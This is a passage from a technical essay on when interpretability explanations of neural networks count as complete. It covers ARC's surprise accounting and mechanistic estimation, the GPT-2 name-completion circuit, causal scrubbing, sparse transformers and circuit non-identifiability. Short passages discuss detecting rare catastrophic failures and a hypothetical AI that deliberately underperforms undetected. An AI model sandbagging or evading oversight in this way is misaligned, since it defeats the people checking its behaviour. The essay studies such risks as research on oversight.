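Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with the same dispute. They argue that people who want to use interpretability in medicine or finance can't wait for a third paper to find out which of two published explanations to believe. They propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time, and develop guidelines for good experiments from these discussions. They also call for audits that trace each claim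 to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on.

For the paper by Chughtai and colleagues, such a record might have listed "the lookup tables contain these matrices" as measured and "the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices" as inferred from inputs and outputs. A later author relying on the second claim would then have known that nobody had examined the step between them. The developers of seL4 already publish a list like this for their proofs.

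Lan and colleagues suggest, as one example guideline, trying a method on a case where it should fail, such as a network with random weights. Wu and colleagues did something similar with the causal experiments and found that those experiments could confirm little. Lan and colleagues present their guidelines as a proposal for debate and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

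A record of dependencies can only include the ones researchers have noticed. The coset account did not mention the constant offsets at the output, so a record of its assumptions would probably have omitted them. Wu and colleagues had to deal with the offsets when they wrote their program, because it couldn't calculate a bound on the logits without them.

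## Counting bits to define full understanding of tiny networks

A guarantee has to allow for the worst that every unexplained part could do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, supported the work on compact proofs, but its researchers don't expect guarantees to be workable for large networks. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, writes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that the main reason is the difficulty of proving that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Mathematicians expect it only because they know of no reason why zeros should be more or less common than other digits.

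ARC's researchers therefore treat an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is a best guess deduced from the weights rather than from sampled runs. A very crude estimate is that a network with ten possible answers will be right 10 per cent of the time.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman and colleagues, illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with an example. Suppose a network reads 20 binary digits, so it has about a million possible inputs, and a rough argument from the weights puts its average output at 0. Someone then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average close to 1. Mechanistic estimation would adjust only for those 100 inputs, raising the estimate to about 0.0001, and would keep it there until someone found a reason for the pattern.

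### Surprise accounting

To decide whether an estimate amounts to full understanding, ARC's researchers count how much about the network is still surprising. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The rule is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

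Bits are counted for every check the explanation relies on that could have come out differently, and for whatever the explanation fails to predict.

Hilton illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, which a final gate combines. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the checks | Bits left unpredicted | Total |
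|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also, the NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so noticing the gate reduces the surprise on each input from 1 bit to 0.415. Combining all the patterns reveals that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, and either a statement or its negation is always true. The third row shows a weakness in using the method to guide research. Stating the pattern of NOTs took 15 bits and reduced the total surprise by barely more than that, so someone who kept only the observations that immediately gave a net reduction in bits might have dropped half of the right answer.

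Hilton knew that there was nothing more to find in his circuit, barring a fluke, because he had made it by choosing the top half at random and copying its negation into the bottom half. For a trained network, ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network, because the selection is then enough to account for the network's performance. If someone generates random networks and keeps one so good that only 1 in 1,024 would match it, the search has applied 10 bits of optimisation.

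By this measure, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total. If the network generalises, an explanation of how it does so may well have a lower total than the table.

The number of bits depends on which alternatives somebody considers possible. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit if the only alternative is AND, but 4 bits if all 16 possible two-input gates are equally likely. In the discussion under Hilton's post, ARC's side concedes that much of the accounting is still "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

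### Three networks that find the second-largest number

In January 2026 ARC published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, along with an account of how far its researchers had got with three of them. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents them as test cases for anyone who wants to understand networks fully. All three find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which process one number at a time and update a short list of values, the hidden state h, after each:

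$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h_t + W_{hi}\,x_t).$$

A last matrix turns the final hidden state into one logit for each position. The inputs are random numbers from the standard bell curve.

The smallest network has two neurons and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, so it just has to pick the smaller. ARC's researchers found they could build a perfect version by hand with every weight equal to 1 or −1. The final values of its neurons are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For inputs 3 and 5, these are 2 and 0, and the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

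The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. The gap between its logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but change from one region of the input plane to another. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the two regions where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost identical.

Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size, takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of four regions takes 4 more. In the last two regions, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, and checking this takes 11 bits per region, or 22 together. The explanation uses 40 bits in total and leaves almost nothing unpredicted.

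The same figures predict how often the network fails. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the line where the logits are equal away from the line x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong only in the two wedges between these lines, one on each side of the origin. Together the wedges span 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π, so the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate, which takes tens of thousands of samples to estimate, is very close to this.

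ARC considers this a full understanding because 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a measurement. The only firm limit on the optimisation is the total size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight is stored in 32 bits.

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region separately would take too many bits, so ARC's researchers looked for approximate symmetries, which allow one check to cover several regions. The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry, because reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two neurons and the two logits. Checking half of the input plane is therefore enough. In a trained network the halves match only roughly, and the mismatch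 adds either bits or error. ARC produced two estimates for the 32-weight network, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling, and ARC thinks that it "more-or-less" understands the network, though with less confidence than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

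The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so checking them would soon cost more bits than the weights contain. ARC's researchers looked for recognisable parts instead and found five neurons that they could read. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. After each new number x, they update approximately as follows:

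$$n_2 \to \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2+n_4), \qquad n_4 \to \mathrm{ReLU}(x-n_2-n_4).$$

For the sequence 3, 5, 4, neuron 2 goes 0, 3, 5 and neuron 4 goes 3, 2, 0. Their sum is always the largest number so far, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat the previous record.

Neuron 7 holds the difference between the largest number and the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the second-to-last number, and neuron 1 ignores the one before that. Leaving out a number is useful for this task because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC's researchers built a network by hand on this principle, with one such feature for each of the ten positions, and it was right 99 per cent of the time.

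But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained one can't be a copy of it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in the hand-built design. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how the errors add up. ARC calls the explanation incomplete because it doesn't give an adequate estimate of the 95.3 per cent. Many researchers would have been satisfied with readable neurons and a working imitation, and the disputed accounts of the permutation networks rested on similar evidence.

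### Matching random sampling

ARC also uses a weaker test, which a mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random sequences takes roughly 29 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method would pass if it matched that precision with the same number of multiplications. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

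The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such a method always exists, given a suitable explanation of the network. If the method had to answer only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so Neyman and colleagues require the method to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

They give a reason for believing the conjecture. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 binary inputs will output 1 half the time, but it does so 49 per cent of the time. Perhaps its gates share inputs in a way that can be identified and explains the difference. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation should state that ten inputs matter and stop, because the rest is chance. The estimator can run the 1,024 cases, or as many as it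 has time for, and still do no worse than a sampler. This is an unusually clear account of where an explanation may end, since it has to cover the circuit's structure but can leave chance results to be computed.

The test suits rare failures because sampling rarely finds them. If a network fails once in a million runs, 10,000 runs will usually show no failures. Neyman and colleagues imagine a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the three estimates.

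Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this can work for networks with random weights. Their method passes a statistical summary of the inputs through the network instead of individual inputs. For example, if x and y are independent and follow the standard bell curve, then 3x − 4y follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so its ReLU averages 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The method does this for a whole layer at a time, tracking averages, correlations between pairs of neurons and, in versions that use more compute, how groups of three or four neurons vary together.

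In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. For rare events, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues compared their method with about 5,700 samples, which took a similar amount of computation. The method's typical error stayed under 30 per cent even for events a hundred times rarer than that many samples could detect.

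These networks are untrained, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect the method to fail partway through training. ARC's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder inductive step. ARC has since run a contest to improve the estimators for random networks. In *Predicting a network without running*, an entrant named jamesrahenry reviewed the methods that others published after the first phase and concluded that mathematics alone was not enough.

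### Attempts on the 432-weight network

ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-weight network, and some tried in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One reader described four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The formula fitted their activity very well (R² of 0.992), but most of the other neurons remained unexamined.

Martin Keane got further. Deleting almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, so the network does use the neurons that ARC could not read. Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral and that its angle encodes a position. A shift about a quarter of the size encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Someone replied to ask whether Keane could turn this into an estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out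 which ReLUs stay active after a large number arrives. This reduces the rest of the calculation to multiplying by a fixed matrix.

That analysis treats a sequence as two numbers with zeros everywhere else. Keane had already found that the network makes no mistakes on such sequences. The analysis may be a good account of how the network succeeds, but the 4.7 per cent of errors all come from the eight numbers it leaves out.

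Another claim appeared in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), where Paul Christiano announced that he was again leading the organisation. A commenter reported a tool that computes the accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. The code is private, and the comment doesn't give the amount of computation, which is half of the challenge. The exact match is also a reason for caution, because a sampled accuracy is reliable to six decimal places only after roughly a hundred billion sequences. The two figures may well come from the same runs. Earlier in the thread, Christiano had written that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone" for ARC.

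### Presuming that unexplained parts are independent

A mechanistic estimate still has to assume something about the parts it doesn't explain. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose that two quantities should count as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. The default estimate for their product is then

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

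Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 191 tries. They are not quite independent, since x + 2 is odd whenever x is, and all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. The corrected estimate seems to match actual counts of primes, but nobody has proved that it always will.

Interpretability researchers already reason like this. In Hilton's example, a curve-detecting neuron in an image network gets its input from an earlier curve detector. Researchers who trace this connection assume that no other neuron cancels it, although they haven't ruled that out. For the networks that find the largest of several numbers, ARC's Gabriel Wu wrote an estimator that approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them. Its results were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were.

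The presumption can fail badly. By the same reasoning, x and x + 1 should both be prime about once in 191 tries, and there should be infinitely many such pairs. But one of the two is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The reasoning assigned a probability of 1 to a false statement because it leaves out the chance of having missed something. In a small circuit from the same paper, treating every gate as independent gives a 47 per cent chance that the circuit outputs 1. The true figure is 25 per cent, because two of the gates share an input.

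The mistake could be enormous for rare catastrophes. If the three one-in-a-million conditions had a common cause and always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

More analysis doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 with nothing else known, so the best guess for their sum is 0. If someone proves that A is 1, the guess rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chose which facts to reveal could deliberately mislead the estimator. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including respect for proofs and indifference to irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all of them.

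The presumption is most doubtful for trained networks, because training selects weights that work together. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part, and think finding the structure will probably require a record of the training. Neyman and colleagues would build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. Christiano thinks the chance that explanations are this easy to find is below 50%.

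### Explanations that people can't read

One objection is that these explanations need not help a person understand anything, and Neyman and colleagues agree. They expect networks to contain structures too complicated for people to grasp in full, and an explanation might be as long and unreadable as the network. An algorithm would read it and return the estimate. Hilton accepts in the post on the tiny networks that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

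A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like if nobody could find the rules of chess in it. Christiano replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games. It should also help find positions that break the assumptions behind the program's success. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, people couldn't learn this by reading the explanation, but the estimated chance of winning would drop in those games. He accepted that the explanation would not teach anyone chess.

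That is a fair answer for someone with a precise question. It doesn't help someone looking for a problem nobody has thought to ask about, like the one researchers found inside CLIP. Christiano also concedes that an AI system might cause harm that an investigation would never detect, in which case asking whether an investigation would find anything wrong would give false comfort.

People already rely on software proofs that nobody reads, but a checker rejects every invalid step in those proofs. Neyman and colleagues don't require their estimator to check whether an explanation is true. They argue that it's enough if the process that writes explanations leads to accurate estimates on average over many training runs. A user with one network would have to trust that its explanation was not one of the bad ones.

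## Language-model circuits tested by ablation

ARC's researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 weights. Language models have millions or billions of weights, so researchers usually try to explain only one narrow behaviour. They look for the parts of the model that produce it and call those parts a circuit. Then they ablate everything outside the circuit. If the behaviour persists, they often consider the circuit finished.

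### Mary, John and the drink

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task, partly because there are published findings to compare with.

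GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, each with 12 heads that move information between positions independently of one another. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, then put one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. If this changed the lead of "Mary" over "John" a lot, they counted the head as important and looked for earlier heads that influenced it. This method, which they call path patching, led them to 26 heads in seven groups.

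| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about each word to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
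| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do the name movers' job when those are missing |

Some of these roles are well supported. When Wang and colleagues fed names through the name movers' weights, the same name came out among the top five logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also separated two signals from the S-inhibition heads, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Reversing the identity signal reduced the lead from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, which means the model preferred "John". The heads therefore rely more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself.

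### Three tests and their scores

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes information about which name.

They call a circuit faithful if its average lead is close to the whole model's. The circuit's average lead was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the model's 3.56. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness more broadly, so that it can also cover the intermediate steps.

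A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them matches the model until someone deletes that route from both. The circuit then fails, but the model can still use the other route. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete only if it stays close to the model when any subset of the circuit's parts is deleted from both. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, they could test only some of them. The circuit stayed close to the model when they deleted random subsets or whole groups of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets that opened a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original lead. These subsets mixed heads from several groups in ways that nobody could interpret.

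The third test, minimality, requires every head to make a difference in at least some situation. All 26 did, though the least important ones made a difference of only about 1 per cent of the original lead.

Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, whereas the full circuit's differed by 0.46. One reason is that the negative name movers lower the lead. Deleting both from the full circuit raises it from 3.10 to 4.07. A researcher who stopped adding heads as soon as the circuit preserved the behaviour could therefore have stopped with half the full circuit's heads and a closer match to the model's lead.

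### What the ablations hid

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly when they deleted all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The lead fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model developed these backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this. The ablation alone would have greatly understated how much the name movers contribute in the intact model. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant and can safely stay a black box.

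Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running as usual in every experiment on the circuit, so the score of 87 per cent measures 26 heads plus all 12 MLP layers. Deleting any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but deleting all of them after the first gave a lead of −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name. Together, these layers evidently do something necessary, but Wang and colleagues left identifying it to future work. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

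The circuit suggested a way to fool GPT-2 small. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it less accurate. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made the model prefer "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, and that the circuit doesn't fully explain what happens in these longer passages.

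### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with small changes to the method. The original paper describes the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tests it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections instead raised the typical score well above 100 per cent. Replacing ablated outputs with those from another sentence, rather than with averages, lowered the score, as did ablating at every word rather than only where the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores below zero. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had used exactly the same method.

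The circuit's score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85 per cent. Taking percentages first gives 75 and 500, which average 288. On the real circuit, taking percentages first also gave much higher scores. Scores for single sentences varied widely, so a circuit that is right on average can still describe many individual cases poorly. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own lead was close to zero.

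Miller and colleagues tested these methods on tiny transformers compiled from a known program instead of trained. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the two values are identical. So the connection belongs to the circuit under the first method but not the second, even though the program is fully known.

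Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In GPT-2 small, a circuit tested by ablating with zeros must include both the parts that make the model produce a name and the parts that determine which name, whereas ablating with averages requires only the second group. I think this is right, and it makes the score less arbitrary than it first appears. But it also means that "87 per cent faithful" is hard to interpret unless the author specifies the ablation as one of the conditions under which the circuit is supposed to work.

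*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests of preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality to six published circuits. In two of the circuits, removing a fifth of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Causal scrubbing

An ablation checks which parts matter but not what they do. Swapping the labels "duplicate-token head" and "name mover" in the table above would leave every score the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a stricter test that also checks the labels.

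Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing the outputs of the model's parts in every way consistent with the explanation, at every step back to the input, and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Suppose that, according to the explanation, a head's output carries only whether the repeated name came first or second. The model should then do just as well when that output is replaced with the head's output on any other sentence where the repeated name came in the same place, whatever the names are. If a part is irrelevant according to the explanation, its output can be replaced with its output on any sentence.

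Replacing a part's output with its real output on another input tests an explanation more strictly than replacing it with an average. If a part's effects cancel out on average, fixing its output at the average does no harm, but using its output from a different sentence can reverse the model's answer.

Redwood Research tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partial explanations kept 88 and 84 per cent of its performance, and the two combined kept 72 per cent. In another model, they tested the standard simple account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same word last time. This account kept only 35 per cent of performance. They revised it so that the heads compare three consecutive words instead of one, and made a few other repairs, which raised the figure to 86 per cent.

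The scores fall as an explanation gets more specific, because each new claim permits more replacements. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than a detailed one that is mostly right, just as a longer compact proof can give a better bound. A threshold such as "stop at 90 per cent" would reward researchers for making less specific claims.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a part that detects one from a part that detects the other. An explanation may also appear to account for more of the behaviour than it does if it omits parts that work against the behaviour, as the negative name movers do. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to an explanation to see whether its score falls sharply.

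Few researchers have adopted the method. One of its authors later wrote that it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, "because they actually are unimpressive". The method gave mediocre results on the name-completion circuit, which helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability. Another researcher replied that the account of modular addition had held up quite well under the same kind of test. This fits the other evidence, since the addition network is far smaller and researchers have examined it in much more detail.

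### Training a network to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models are large partly because each neuron connects to everything in the layers around it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training instead of the analysis. They trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is not zero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. (Gao's case for full understanding draws on these circuits.)

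They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looks for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that keeps the loss down to 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent, while guessing between the two would give a loss of 0.69. They chose this threshold, and a stricter one gives a larger circuit. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance on the task.

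Gao and colleagues freeze each omitted part at its average over all the training data. This is stricter than the method of Wang and colleagues, who averaged over sentences with the same wording, so their averages still indicated that a name should come next. An average over all kinds of code contains almost no information specific to the task, so the circuit has to supply that information.

They had also tried swapping in values from a paired example and found that this made good scores much easier to get. In one task, the model has to recall whether a variable is a set or a piece of text. Both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them doesn't disturb the part of the model that carries the name. A researcher could therefore omit that part from the circuit and still get a good score, even though the model needs it.

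The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and similar single numbers) and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where a positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one. This account leaves no MLP layer unexamined, because the two neurons are simple enough to describe completely. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Some nodes also have a different meaning on other code.

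A second circuit predicted failures that would be hard to guess from the model's behaviour. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. These failures are better evidence for the circuit than its loss is, because nobody had used long lists to find it.

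Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. The team has begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two. In one experiment, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark.

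Even these circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. On some tasks, exchanging two values that supposedly mean the same thing hurts performance. Replacing the omitted parts with real values from other code also hurts performance much more than replacing them with averages. Gao and colleagues think that using averages seldom makes a circuit look better than it is, but they accept that full confidence requires some version of causal scrubbing.

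*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. It also warns that one weight can serve many circuits and contribute differently to each. A researcher who has finished explaining one circuit may therefore know only one of the roles its weights play.

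### Many circuits that pass the same test

All of this assumes that there is one circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that compute the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

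Each circuit can also be interpreted in many ways. For example, one can compute "exclusive or" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the same neurons may fit either description. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total. Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for them. They found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

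Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations the first method produced from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. In the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the problem. Many of the circuits must share most of their neurons, and a function with two binary inputs constrains an explanation very little. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues would also reject some of them, since a circuit that leaves out another working route is incomplete. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still doesn't single out one explanation, and anyone who claims that the problem disappears in large models has to show why. The two conflicting accounts of the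 permutation networks show that the problem can arise in practice.

Méloux and colleagues accept that a pragmatist may not mind having several explanations. Someone who only wants to predict or control the behaviour can use any circuit that works, and may stop when one passes. For someone who wants to know how the network does the task, a passing circuit shows only that these parts can do it. Going further requires an experiment for which the surviving explanations predict different results. The tests on long lists, for example, could have contradicted the bracket circuit.

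### When any algorithm fits any network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind explanations that start from an algorithm. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if it is a faithful simplification of what the network does inside. The researcher needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

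For name completion, the algorithm might have one variable, which records whether the first or second name is the repeated one. A researcher takes the part of the activations that corresponds to this variable from a sentence that repeats the first name and puts it into a sentence that repeats the second. According to the algorithm, the answer should switch to the other name. The score is the proportion of such exchanges in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

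Most researchers allow only linear maps, though the theory doesn't require this. In practice, they rotate the activation vector and then choose some of its entries. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

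A complicated enough map can produce this result by containing the algorithm itself. If every sentence produces distinct activations, the map can identify the sentence from them, compute the algorithm's answer, and rearrange the activations to produce that answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen with maps that researchers can train in practice. They used language models of four sizes with random weights, which could not complete the sentences. With a flexible map, the exchanges still agreed with the algorithm 100 per cent of the time, so by this measure an untrained network had implemented the algorithm perfectly.

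The map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not seen in training. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the repeated one. Linear maps gave more believable results, with scores that rose roughly as the model learned the task. The researchers find this suggestive but admit they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. There is also good evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

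Counting bits would make that trade-off explicit, because a map that memorises thousands of sentences would add many bits to the explanation. Without such a penalty, a perfect score does not justify stopping, and the researcher should at least test the map on new names and on a network with random weights. Linear maps need these checks too. Some scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

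## Attribution graphs that freeze attention and carry error terms

The explanation of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small did not cover the MLP layers. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, replaces these layers with an easier-to-interpret substitute, then traces how a single prompt leads to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

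### From a prompt to a graph

The stand-in is a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs from the same inputs. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The transcoder therefore has far more units, called features, and its training penalises it for using many at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each position in a text. Researchers label a feature, such as "Texas", by reading the passages that activate it. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

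Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model and changed nothing else. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's 50 per cent of the time. They tested only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

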